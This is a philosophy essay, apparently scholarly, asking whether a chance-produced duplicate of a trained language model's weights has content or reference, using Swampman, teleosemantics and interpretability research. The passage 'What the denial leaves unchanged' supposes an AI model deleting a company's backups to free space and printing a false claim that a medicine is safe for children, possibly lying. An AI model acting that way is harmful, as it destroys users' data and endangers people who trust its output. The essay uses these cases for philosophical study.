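The table that pairs numbers with pieces of text belongs to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into numbers and back. Developers usually build the table with a program that finds the letter sequences that occur often in a large body of human writing. Common words get their own entries, while the tokenizer represents rarer ones as a series of fragments.

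Suppose "Canberra" has its own entry in the vocabulary table because people wrote about Canberra often enough. When the duplicate's calculation selects that entry, the program prints a copy of it. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, there is then a good case that the printed word refers, as there is for a word that their random program copies from a page. This conflicts with the blanket denial that the duplicate's words refer, even though its weights have no history.

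The tokenizer supplies words but doesn't arrange them, so each word in "Canberra has cold winters" may refer, but nothing connects their order to human writing. The tokenizer also doesn't distinguish between things that share a name. Its entry for "Perth" comes from texts about both the Australian city and the Scottish one. A rare surname that the duplicate puts together from three fragments has no entry from which to inherit a reference. A trained model's weights link such fragments to the texts in which people wrote the whole name, but the duplicate's weights don't.

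Koch would probably reject even the limited claim about "Canberra", because the table preserves the word's spelling but doesn't ensure that the duplicate uses it as people do. The same question arises if a rubber stamp falls off a shelf and prints "Canberra" on the floor. The mark seems to be the city's name, but it also seems that nobody has referred to the city.

### What the prompt supplies

A name in a prompt already has its own causal link to the thing it names. Suppose a user types, "My dog Canberra won't eat. What should I do?" and the duplicate prints, "Take Canberra to a vet if this lasts more than a day." The user named the dog and typed the name, and the duplicate repeated it. If the dog had been called Biscuit, the duplicate would have printed "Biscuit". So the name in the output depends on the name in the prompt, which depends on the dog.

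Koch allows that a chatbot could inherit a name's reference from a chat message, though only for that chat, since most current models don't add prompts to their training data. The duplicate's case is harder, because nobody built its weights to repeat names faithfully. On a strict reading of Koch's condition, an accidental mechanism can't substitute for training. But Koch says the condition is meant to rule out departures from earlier use, as in the aardvark example, and the duplicate's copying prevents these just as effectively as the trained model's does. Similarly, if someone shouts a friend's name across a valley, the echo is still that friend's name, even though nobody built the valley to produce echoes.

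The dog's name also passes the test that Grindrod takes from Millikan. The user typed "Canberra" because the name is useful for talking about the dog, and that usefulness is part of why the name appears in the output.

Now suppose that, in a new conversation, the user types only "Name a city" and the duplicate prints "Canberra", the same word from the same file as before. In the trained model, the first use refers to the dog through the prompt, and the second refers to the city through the training text. The duplicate's first use refers to the dog for the same reason. Its second use has no chain to the city through the weights, and at best has the weak link through the tokenizer's table. So the duplicate's word has a better claim to refer to the dog, which the prompt only just introduced, than to the city, even though the weights seem to contain a lot of information about the city.

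Many outputs combine the two kinds of word. If the user types "The capital of Australia is" and the duplicate adds "Canberra", the user has supplied "Australia" and most of the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that takes a human-written sentence and swaps in another name from its data. They think its output, such as "Plato was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, because it keeps the structure of the original. By that standard, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" could be meaningful, and true, even when the duplicate supplies the last word. For Koch, "Canberra" would still not refer, so the sentence would not state the right answer even though it contains the right word.

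### What readers supply

Perhaps the duplicate's words refer because people read them as English. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) give readers an important role but think that history matters too. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary AI system that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. They argue that the system's surroundings and past explain why this number is about credit, and that looking inside the network won't show this, just as looking at the threads in a banknote won't show why it has value. With different training data, the same program could have ended up assessing people's politics. If that is right, a SmartCredit that arose by chance would print "550" without rating anybody's credit.

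Theories like this one were developed for people, so Cappelen and Dever ask how to adapt them to machines. They suggest choosing the interpretation that gives interpreters the most knowledge. The duplicate's words could then refer, but only for readers who have reason to trust its output, such as those who know that its file matches the trained model's. The same printed sentence might be meaningful to one reader and not to another, which is an odd result for a theory of reference.

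Lederman and Mahowald raise a more general problem for theories that rely on readers. A species of frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak might sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, but the croak still wouldn't be the English word "rain".

Readers can still refer with words they get from the duplicate. Someone who already knows of Canberra and repeats the duplicate's sentence about it refers to the city through their own chain. With an unfamiliar name, reference depends on whom the reader means. Suppose Luke first sees the name "Peano" when the duplicate prints it unprompted, and he asks a friend who Peano was. If he means whoever his source meant, his chain ends in noise. If he takes the word for an ordinary name and means whoever other people call "Peano", he refers to the mathematician, because their use of the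 name connects him to Peano.

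## Is it acceptable to say that the duplicate has no content?

Function-based theories imply that the duplicate's internal states are about nothing. Many philosophers think a theory with this kind of consequence must be false. They developed the objection for Swampman, who so clearly seems to have thoughts that a theory denying it looks mistaken. Some defenders of these theories accept the consequence, and others argue that it doesn't follow.

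### The case against the denial

Fodor stated the objection in 1994, in a passage that Jackman quotes in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*. Fodor thought that an unbiased person would credit Swampman with many of Davidson's thoughts, such as that it is Wednesday and that water is wet. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would if he came across some, and Fodor held that content depends on such facts about what would happen. The intuition that Swampman has thoughts doesn't depend on whether these facts can fix content. Jackman calls the intuition very robust, and adds that it would be hard to excuse Swampman from responsibility for his actions because he doesn't think.

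The duplicate invites a similar reaction. Suppose a user asks it to plan a week of dinners for a guest who is allergic to fish, then complains that Tuesday's Caesar salad has anchovies in the dressing. The duplicate prints an apology, a suggestion for a different salad, and a warning that the Worcestershire sauce in Friday's stew also contains anchovies. The trained model would have printed the same replies. Anyone who takes them as evidence that the trained model represents fish or Friday's stew seems to have the same evidence that the duplicate does.

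Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) discusses a version of Swampman by David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to treat patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. A defender of teleosemantics can say that such an implant has a history of a sort, through the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it. So Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suppose instead that passing molecules happen to form a perfect replica of the implant overnight, and the surgeon uses the replica by mistake. The patient recovers completely. It would be absurd for the patient to complain, on hearing this, that the implant had no history of selection.

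A company could make the same mistake with weights and run the duplicate for a day in place of the trained model. Customers who found out would be unlikely to ask for a refund just because the duplicate had no training history.

Papineau's student Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen raised a moral version of the objection. If Swamp-people have no thoughts, it seems to follow that we may kill and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious, which would be reason enough to spare them. Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On the usual view, killing is clearly wrong only when the victim can make plans, form relationships and pursue projects, all of which require states with content. Louise Antony had already raised the moral question in the title of her 1996 paper, "Equal Rights for Swamp-Persons".

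### Papineau's comparison with water

The usual reply was that a good theory may overrule a few intuitions, much as our modern concept of fish excludes whales, an example from Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016). Papineau once gave this reply himself, but Sundt-Ohlsen's question persuaded him that it was too crude.

Papineau argued in 2001 that intuitions about the duplicate are irrelevant. People could recognise water as the clear, tasteless liquid they could drink long before chemists discovered that H2O plays this role. Belief has an everyday role too. Roughly, it is a state that things in the world typically cause and that leads to suitable behaviour. According to Papineau, teleosemantics is the claim that, in the actual world, states with a history of selection play this role.

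Suppose you were dying of thirst in an alien desert and found a pool of clear, drinkable XYZ. You would drink it, and nobody thinks this counts against the discovery that water is H2O. Similarly, we would care about Swamp-people and be satisfied with the accidental implant because something in them would play the role of belief, even though it would be a different kind of thing from what actually plays that role.

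This answer doesn't commit anyone to saying that Swampman has no beliefs. He has none if the word "belief" always names the kind of state that plays the role of belief in our world, but he has many if it names whatever plays that role in the situation under discussion. In 2001 Papineau accepted either reading, since he thought the choice was about English usage. So a supporter of teleosemantics could agree that the duplicate would have content if it existed.

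The answer does depend on there being no actual swampman. Papineau conceded in 2001 that actual counterexamples would be a real threat, although a theory could explain away a few of them. In 2016 he went further and wrote that if a swampman existed, teleosemantics would be false, because representing creatures would no longer all share a history of selection. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to exploit this dependence by rebuilding the objection with real organisms in place of the imaginary man.

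Neural networks give this worry a new form, because chance duplicates of very small networks are easy to make. One such network reads an image of three by three pixels and has one weight per pixel, either plus one or minus one. It adds up the weights of the dark pixels and switches on if the total is at least four. With the right nine weights, it switches on for a plus sign with at most one wrong pixel. Training could find these weights, but there are only 512 possible settings, so about 1,950 of a million random files would contain them. If training gives the trained network a state that represents plus signs, there could easily be thousands of actual networks that do the same thing without any such history.

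Papineau can reply that a plus-sign detector does too little to play the role of belief, and that seems right. A network that does enough to be a serious candidate has far too many weights for the right file to arise by chance, so the actual chance duplicates are all very simple and don't threaten his answer. But some teleosemantic theories attribute representations even to bacteria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Millikan's is one of them. Someone who holds such a theory would find it harder to dismiss the nine weights as too simple.

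### Is content like water?

Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau, 2022) sets out the objection and tries to answer it. People discovered that water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes something water. Being H2O is a better candidate because it explains the features by which people recognise water. A history of selection, by contrast, doesn't seem to explain what a belief does now. The present structure of the brain explains that, and Swampman has the same structure.

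The objection is even clearer for a language model, because someone with the program, weights, input and random seed could calculate the output without knowing whether anyone had trained the model.

Papineau replies that Schulte is asking for the wrong explanation. Things form a kind because they share many features, and the essence of the kind is whatever explains why those features occur together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, can swoop, and have large beaks or mouths. They share this combination because natural selection shaped all of them to catch insects in the air, not because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

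Papineau thinks representation is one of these kinds. Many animals have systems that respond to a range of circumstances, recognise the same thing from varied evidence, build complex representations out of simpler ones and adjust through learning. These systems evolved separately many times, so their similarity needs explaining, and he thinks they are alike because selection shaped each of them to fit behaviour to circumstances. He concludes that representation consists in having been through such selection. He therefore gives up the neutral position he held in 2001 and says that Swampman definitely wouldn't represent anything.

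This gives history something to explain, but it may not answer the original objection. Papineau accepts that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to be one, so a bat that formed by accident this evening and spent the night catching moths would not be one. Most people would probably say that it was, and that selection explains why there are so many others. They could likewise say that Swampman has representations, and that selection explains why so many other creatures have them.

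Taken literally, Papineau's wording also excludes every language model. He says that a representational system is one that natural selection has shaped to enable animals to tailor their behaviour to their circumstances. Elsewhere he allows that learning can provide functions, so a broader version could include trained models while still excluding the duplicate. But the case for treating representation as a single kind rests on similarities among animals, and someone would have to show that trained networks share enough of them.

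Schulte, who was not trying to refute teleosemantics, suggested that its supporters appeal to the everyday idea that true judgements meet a standard that false ones don't, and say that selection explains this standard. Papineau doubts that this works, because selection can't explain why anyone really ought to judge truly. Evolution may have designed our knuckles for hitting people, but that is no reason to hit anyone. A weaker standard, like the convention against wearing socks with sandals, doesn't need selection, because supporters of any theory that separates true states from false ones can call the true ones correct.

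According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte also argued that anyone who admits that a thinking Swampman is even possible can't claim to have reduced content to selection. If he is right, Papineau's 2001 position is unstable, and supporters of teleosemantics have to say that Swampman doesn't think.

### Real kinds

Millikan has always said that the duplicate has no content, and in *On Swampkinds* she considers whether the disagreement is more than verbal. She borrows an example from William James, whose camping party walked around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept moving so that its belly always faced them. They argued about whether they had gone around the squirrel. They had been to the north, east, south and west of it, but never behind it. Going around something usually involves both, so ordinary usage doesn't settle what to say when only one happens. Similarly,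 a human thought usually comes with an evolutionary past, a personal past, certain wiring in the head and certain dealings with the surroundings. Swampman has only some of these, and perhaps it is up to us whether to call what he does thinking.

Millikan argues that there is a real issue, because a science needs what she calls "real kinds", groups whose members are alike for a reason rather than by luck, so that we can learn about some by studying others. Dissecting one frog teaches a student about frogs in general because frogs inherit copies of their genes from earlier frogs and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Humans are a real kind for the same reason. Swampman and Davidson also form a real kind, with only two members, because they have the same inner structure. But the only real kind that includes both Swampman and you is the kind that includes all physical objects.

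Millikan accepts that we can infer facts about Swampman from facts about humans. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, so Swampman probably has one too. But she says that this inference depends entirely on Swampman's match with Davidson, because nothing about being human makes Swampman salivate. A series of swamp-things, each differing from the last by one molecule, could lead from him to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower, and no natural boundary would separate the people from the rest.

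The same is true of the weight files. An engineer who has tested several trained models can predict that the next one will finish common proverbs, because developers train their models in similar ways on similar text. Those tests give the engineer no reason to expect a random file to finish proverbs. The duplicate will finish them, but the engineer can predict this only by examining its weights or knowing which trained model it matches.

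Millikan's argument shows that the duplicate doesn't belong with trained models in general, but not yet that the duplicate lacks content. Swampman has a salivation reflex although he isn't human, so perhaps he can have beliefs too. Millikan answers that some descriptions make sense only relative to a group. Swampman is neither tall nor short, because he has no species to be compared with. Similarly, nothing makes one use of his brain correct and another incorrect. If his brain makes good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that he doesn't think, because she holds that thinking needs a purpose.

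So the argument depends on whether content is more like height for a human or like salivating. Someone who already agrees that content needs functions will say it is like height, while Fodor would have said it is like salivating. Millikan shows that her theory can deny Swampman's thoughts without being arbitrary, but her appeal to real kinds gives Fodor no independent reason to change his mind.

Neander tried to explain the intuition away. In nature, anything that looks intricately designed for a purpose is the product of selection, so we habitually infer functions from appearances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that this habit misleads us in imaginary cases where the design is an accident. The habit must be at least as strong with fluent text, because almost nobody has read a sensible paragraph that came from noise rather than from a person or a program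 that people built. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the intuition, but it isn't evidence that the intuition is false, because people would have the same habit whether or not the duplicate's states had content.

### A car from a whirlwind

Dretske tried to produce the opposite intuition with an example that Ryder describes in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*. A whirlwind happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. The dial on its dashboard looks like a fuel gauge, but it doesn't have the function of indicating the fuel level, so on Dretske's view it doesn't represent that level. He hoped that people who agreed about the dial would come to agree about Swampman.

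One could object that a fuel gauge is a poor model for a mind. A gauge represents fuel because engineers made it for that purpose and drivers read it that way, so it would represent nothing without them. A person's thoughts don't seem to depend on a designer or a reader. The objection is weaker for language models, because engineers build them to produce output for people to read. Someone who thinks of a model as a complicated instrument should find the fuel gauge a closer comparison than Swampman.

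Ryder tries to make it easier to accept that Swampman's states have no content. Most people grant that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother because he has never met her, and Ryder argues that all mental representation needs such causal contact. Ryder's example is a machine that makes a mould of any object put in it, shrinks the mould and casts a small plastic copy. A plastic hat from this machine represents a particular hat because that hat was its template. If the machine broke down and produced a blob that looked like Elvis Presley, the blob wouldn't represent Elvis. On the theory Ryder defends, the cortex works similarly but copies regularities in the world rather than shapes. Swampman's brain cells had no templates, so the cells that match Davidson's cells for red don't represent red, just as those that match his cells for his mother don't represent her.

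Ryder then gives Swampman a pragmatic sort of content in place of ordinary content. Swampman's brain contains a structure that matches Davidson's house, and he uses it to find his way around, much as a hiker could use a rock that happened to have the shape of the house. An observer can therefore treat the structure as being about the house, and can say that Swampman opened the door because he expected to find Davidson's mother inside. Ryder adds that Swampman can still have beliefs and desires, because a state's causal role makes it a belief, but these beliefs are neither true nor false.

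The difference between the two sorts of content shows up in mistakes. If Davidson applies his concept of a beech to an elm, he has a false thought, because the concept's history makes it a concept of beeches. If one of Swampman's structures fits beeches and elms equally well, there is no reason to say it is about one rather than the other. The duplicate has the same problem. Suppose it prints a biography that is half right about each of two minor poets with the same surname. If the trained model printed it, the texts that shaped the relevant weights might settle which poet the model was getting wrong, but the duplicate has no training history that could settle this.

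Ryder concedes that the argument depends on the theory of the cortex, which experiments could show to be wrong. The argument also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because their templates, if they have any, are texts rather than trees and houses. Still, pragmatic content describes the duplicate quite well. It lets a user say that the duplicate's answer was about Canberra, and it explains why saying so is useful. An opponent may object that content which supports the same explanations and predictions is just content. The answer depends on whether something other than history can settle the unclear cases, such as the two poets.

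### Is the intuition weaker for a model than for a man?

The objection is only as strong as the intuition behind it. Ryder reports that in an informal survey of colleagues who want to explain the mind in terms of natural science, Swampman was the main reason they did not adopt teleosemantics. But these philosophers were thinking about a man, and there are reasons to expect a weaker reaction to a weight file.

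One reason is consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find it plausible that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman has experiences as soon as he exists. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Among teleosemanticists, Dretske denied that experience depends only on the present state of the body, while Neander and Papineau held that a creature could be conscious without representing anything. Teleosemanticists need one of these answers for Swampman. They need one for the duplicate only if the trained model has experiences, and it is much more doubtful that the model has them than that Davidson did.

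Another reason is that everyone agrees Davidson had thoughts, but not everyone agrees that a trained model's states have content. Cojocariu, for example, thinks that a model trained on text lacks the connection to the world that reference requires. On that view, the duplicate has no less content than the original, so there is no difference between them to explain.

The intuition also depends on the surroundings. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor suggests that even people who share it would credit Swampman with few thoughts or none in a world that didn't suit his abilities, where the air had no oxygen and the light was too chaotic to carry information. Someone could easily change the duplicate's surroundings in this way by shuffling the table that pairs numbers with pieces of text. The weights and the arithmetic would stay the same, but prompts would reach the model as nonsense and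 its output would be word salad. Few people who saw only that output would feel sure that something in the machine was thinking about Canberra. Much of the intuition about the duplicate therefore seems to come from its readable English, which depends on software that people wrote.

None of this helps someone who attributes content to trained models because of what they can do. Anyone who says that a trained model represents fish because it can revise a menu must, to be consistent, say the same of the duplicate, which can revise the menu too. A supporter of teleosemantics has to say that performance is only evidence of content, and that it is good evidence because, in practice, everything that performs this well has a suitable history.

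People concerned with AI safety may not mind denying that the duplicate has content. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* considers a definition of reference that relies on past optimisation. Its author would be mostly happy to say that Swampman's thoughts don't refer in this sense, because the case requires a "thermodynamic miracle" and doesn't seem important for safety.

It is odd to say that the duplicate has no content, but less odd than saying that Swampman has no thoughts. Neither oddity seems enough to refute a theory that does well elsewhere, though whether teleosemantics does so is a separate question. None of these replies shows that content needs a history. The case for that has to come from what the theory explains, such as misrepresentation.

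### What the denial leaves unchanged

Denying that the duplicate has content doesn't change any prediction about what it will do. If the trained model answers 83 of 100 exam questions correctly, the duplicate prints the same 83 correct answers. If the trained model can write a working program for breaking into a server, so can the duplicate. If developers trained the original to refuse such requests, the duplicate prints the same refusals, and any wording that gets past them in one model also works on the other.

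The same is true when other software carries out a model's outputs as commands. Suppose the trained model has access to a company's files and deletes the backups to free up space. The duplicate would issue the same command in the same situation, and the backups would be just as hard to recover. A historical theory may imply that nothing in the duplicate represented the backups, but that is no reason to give the duplicate access to them.

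Denying that the duplicate has content changes which descriptions of it are literally true. Suppose the trained model prints that a medicine is safe for children when it isn't, and some of the model's internal states represent the medicine as dangerous. There is then a case for calling the output a lie. The duplicate prints the same sentence, but on a historical theory it can't be lying, because none of its states represents the medicine. The sentence is equally dangerous to a child whose parent believes it, whichever model printed it, and a safety team would have the same reason to block it.

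## Would a laboratory miss the duplicate's history?

The duplicate does exactly what the trained model does, whatever a theory of content implies about it. In *What really lives in the swamp*, Andrew Richmond uses the same fact about Swampman to argue against teleosemantics. He asks whether scientists studying Swampman would ever need the history Swampman lacks. If they wouldn't, explanations that mention representations don't rely on history, and Richmond concludes that history should play no part in the definition of representation.

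### Taking something away from an explanation

Richmond accepts Millikan's reply about real kinds, so never claims that Swampman represents anything. Richmond's argument is about whether scientists' explanations would work less well on Swampman.

Richmond gives a parallel from physics. A student learns that quantum mechanics refers to observers and concludes that quantum effects depend on consciousness. The teacher asks the student to imagine a universe without conscious beings, in which a physics laboratory appears by chance and happens to start a standard experiment. Quantum mechanics would predict and explain the result as well as it does here. Its explanations therefore don't rely on consciousness, and a definition of "observation" suited to those explanations should leave consciousness out. The teacher doesn't have to show that such a universe is possible, or that anything in it genuinely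 counts as observation.

Richmond compares this to ablation, in which neuroscientists disable part of a brain, or study a patient who has lost it, to see which tasks it contributes to. Damage to the lateral occipital-temporal cortex on both sides of the brain can make people bad at recognising objects without affecting how they reach for and grasp them, so researchers inferred that the region contributes to recognition but not to grasping. The damaged brain doesn't need to be an example of an intact one, because the inference only assumes that both brains perform the task in the same way. Richmond proposes removing history from the thing scientists are explaining and seeing whether the explanation suffers.

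### The blind trial

Suppose Davidson survives the lightning, and he and Swampman volunteer at different neuroscience laboratories. Neither laboratory knows which man it has. Each studies how its volunteer remembers things and finds his way around, using questionnaires, reaction times, brain scans and computer models. Each explains his performance partly by what his brain states represent.

Richmond first argues that Swampman's abilities must have some explanation, because he is a physical system like any other. The laboratory would look for it with the usual methods, just as scientists study animals whose evolutionary past they don't know. Its models would predict his behaviour as accurately as the other laboratory's models predict Davidson's, reveal as much about his brain, and be as useful to a doctor. So history contributes nothing to the success of these explanations. Richmond concludes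 that the definition of representation shouldn't mention history, relying on a premise that teleosemanticists themselves use against Swampman, that the definition of a scientific kind should depend on its role in explanations.

The argument covers only explanations of how someone's present organisation produces their present abilities. A biologist who wants to know how brains evolved still has to study the past.

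Hacohen (2022), in *The Problem with Appealing to History in Defining Neural Representations*, had already argued that many explanations in cognitive neuroscience don't depend on history. Hacohen concluded instead that teleosemantics would give representations no explanatory role in these cases. That would be awkward for the theory's supporters, who often recommend it as an account of what neuroscientists mean by "representation".

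### Compensation, hidden resources and a morning's learning

An ablation experiment can mislead if another part of the brain takes over the function of the removed part. Richmond therefore considers whether something might compensate for Swampman's missing history. For example, the laboratory studying Swampman might rely more on his behaviour and less on his brain scans, or add assumptions to its models. But neither laboratory knows which man it is studying, so neither has a reason to change its methods.

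Removing one factor from an experiment can also introduce another. In 2016 Hartle and Wilcox were studying depth cues that require two eyes, and found that people could still judge depth without them because the images contained accidental cues that worked with one eye. Removing Swampman's history changes where he started the day, in a swamp rather than a bed, but it is hard to see how this would help anyone explain his memory.

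Teleosemanticists who count learning as selection think Swampman begins to acquire a history as soon as he walks out of the swamp. Richmond replies that Swampman could go to the laboratory sooner. Besides, most of these philosophers think evolution matters too. If a few minutes of learning can support the explanations as well as a lifetime of learning and millions of years of evolution, they have to say why their theory needs the longer history.

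A critic might also object that the second laboratory succeeds only because philosophers stipulated that Swampman matches Davidson. Richmond answers that the stipulation is good experimental design, like making the cardboard cutout shown to a frog resemble real prey except in the features under test.

### Two identical files

The claim that both laboratories would get the same results follows from arithmetic for weight files, whereas for brains it is a prediction about an experiment nobody can run. If one laboratory has a trained model and the other has its chance duplicate, researchers in both can train probes to read facts from the activations, as others did with the Othello model. They can set some activations to zero, which is the network version of ablation. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, such as one that makes its answers more polite. Each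 test is a calculation from the weights, the inputs and the researchers' settings, so if these match, the results match to the last digit, as the two models' outputs do.

The worries about compensation and hidden resources also disappear, because the two calculations are the same at every step. Short-term learning is less of a worry too, because running a model doesn't change its weight file, whereas Swampman's brain changes while scientists study it.

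A laboratory can learn about a model's preferences without knowing its past. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tested three small models on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave the models random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each string. Random strings give no evidence for any particular shift, so any consistent preference comes from the model. They estimated that preference by roughly averaging the log-probabilities the model assigns to each shift, then pulling the result slightly towards equal odds. All three models had clear preferences, and one strongly favoured a single shift.

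A laboratory would find the same preferences in a chance duplicate. But Cheng and colleagues suggest that the strong preference might reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. If so, the model presumably got it from the training text, which can't explain the duplicate's preference because the duplicate was never trained.

### What the training explains

A defender of historical theories can use this difference to answer Richmond. Both laboratories can explain how the model works, but only the first can explain why its internal structure fits the world. In the Othello model, for example, training kept the pattern that tracks the square E4 because it helped, while the duplicate has that pattern by luck. Researchers who know how a model was trained can also identify where it is likely to fail before they test it.

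In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made predictions of this kind by considering what problems a system was shaped to solve, as biologists do. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and need to find them again, so one would expect them to have good spatial memories. In tests of spatial memory, they do better than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. Language models spend most of their training predicting text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

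"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and the results supported its prediction that the models would do better when the answer was probable or the task was common. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97 per cent for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones. The cipher's shift also mattered. A shift of 13 appears in internet text over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was in a shift of 12, it printed "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

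Those models are now old, and later training has removed many of these errors. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better, and on the original tests it scored about as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues point out that both results make sense if o1's training combined reasoning with next-word prediction.

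A chance duplicate of GPT-4 would make all of GPT-4's errors, including the sentence about the apocalypse. GPT-4 printed a probable sentence instead of the right one because training on text had produced weights that favour probable strings of words. The duplicate would print the same sentence because it has the same weights, but its weights would not have come from training.

Some explanations that seem to be about training rely only on properties a model could have without it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even a well-trained model should make certain errors, because its developers fit it to the distribution of human text. The mathematics compares the model's probabilities with those of the text. Training explains why a real model's probabilities are close to the text's, but the errors follow from that closeness, so the same reasoning would apply to a random file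 of weights whose probabilities happened to be just as close.

### What the blind trial hides

The cipher results expose a gap in the blind trial. Both laboratories would assume that training produced their file, and both might use this assumption to decide what to test. In the duplicate's laboratory, the assumption would be false but would still lead to the right experiments. So the trial shows that a mistake about history did the researchers no harm, but it doesn't show that they made no use of history.

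Suppose someone tells the second laboratory that its weights came from noise, but not that they match a trained model's. The researchers would have no reason to expect the duplicate to do worse on improbable sentences. They could still find this pattern by testing, and then predict the duplicate's errors as well as anyone. If they had known about the matching model's training, they would have known where to look and saved time.

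Researchers have to check such predictions even for trained models, because a model's errors depend on how people run it as well as on its training. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent of the time with extensive reasoning. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested whether seven models could tell which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. Without reasoning, they did little or no better than guessing in most conditions, because they gave too much weight to the last few letters. With reasoning, they weighted all the positions almost equally. The uneven weighting is part of how a model processes its input now, so this explanation of the errors would hold for a duplicate too.

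Other research requires a training history. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of a model that its developers saved during training, to find out when it starts giving in to users. In one test, the model has apparently judged whether it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user then disagrees. The duplicate has no earlier versions to compare. But this research is about how a tendency developed, and Richmond never denied that such questions require history.

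The explanations that need a training history also rarely cite content. McCoy and colleagues explain GPT-4's errors by what it was trained to do and by how probable various strings are, without needing to say that any of its internal states is about anything. The E4 explanation comes closer to citing content, since it says that training kept a pattern because the pattern followed a square. But this explains why the model has the pattern. To explain a particular move, a researcher cites the pattern itself, which the duplicate also has.

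### Does success need a history?

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a reason to think that explanations that cite content need history. In these explanations, behaviour succeeds because the system represents things correctly and fails because it misrepresents them. This requires some fact about which outcomes count as successes, and Shea argues that in simple systems only history can provide it.

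Shea imagines two systems that arise by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so the object bounces off the edge of its hand. If success is whatever a system reliably achieves, Misser succeeds when it misses, and an occasional catch is a failure. If an accident then made Catcher behave like Misser, this definition would imply that Catcher had switched to a new goal and was achieving it, although we would like to say that it now gets the object's path wrong. If learning had shaped Catcher to catch things, that history would make its misses failures.

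Richmond answers a similar objection in a footnote, arguing that a cognitive scientist can try to explain why people given certain cues get from one place to another more often than chance would predict. This pattern of behaviour needs explaining whether or not evolution made arriving count as a success. Richmond also cites Louise Antony's example of a cancer doctor, who would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas.

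The reply works well for the Othello model. The rules of the game determine which moves are legal, and the researchers chose to measure legality. If another random file reliably picked illegal moves by using an internal board, researchers could explain its moves by citing the board, just as they do for a model that picks legal moves. They wouldn't first have to decide whether the file was failing at Othello or succeeding at something else.

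Training history might still determine whether the E4 pattern is mistaken when it appears in an unusual position where the opponent holds the square. But both laboratories can list these positions and predict the resulting moves, and calling the pattern mistaken would not improve their predictions.

Shea allows that scientists could explain a duplicate of a simple system as if it had representations, but thinks such explanations would tell us less. In nature, a history of selection or learning tends to go together with reliable results and with internal states that track the surroundings. This combination is why explanations that cite content work so well across many different animals. It gives us good reason to expect such an explanation to work on the next animal or trained model, but it doesn't make the explanation of one file any better than the explanation of an identical one.

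A teleosemanticist can still say that only the first laboratory's explanations are literally true. Richmond notes that people often give useful explanations that aren't literally true, as when they model traffic as a fluid. But if the second laboratory's explanations are just as useful without being true, the usefulness of citing content is no evidence that content depends on history.

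## Can content be fixed without any history?

Several theories base content on what a system does now or how it is organised now, so on these theories the duplicate could have content as soon as someone runs it. Their main difficulty is explaining error. On a historical theory, a state is mistaken when it fails to do what selection or training kept it for. The duplicate has no such past, and most alternative accounts of error turn out to need either a history or somebody's interests to determine when one of its states is wrong.

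Suppose someone runs the chance duplicate of the Othello model on the record of a game in which nobody has played on the square B2 and the player to move has a disc on C3. The duplicate's activations still contain the pattern that almost always occurs with an opponent's disc on B2. If there were such a disc, a new disc on A1 would trap it against the disc on C3, so the duplicate gives A1 a high probability. But B2 is empty and a disc on A1 would trap nothing, so the move is illegal. The trained model would do the same, and under a historical theory its B2 pattern can count as a mistake. Does any other theory imply that the duplicate's pattern is a mistake too?

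### Functions from control

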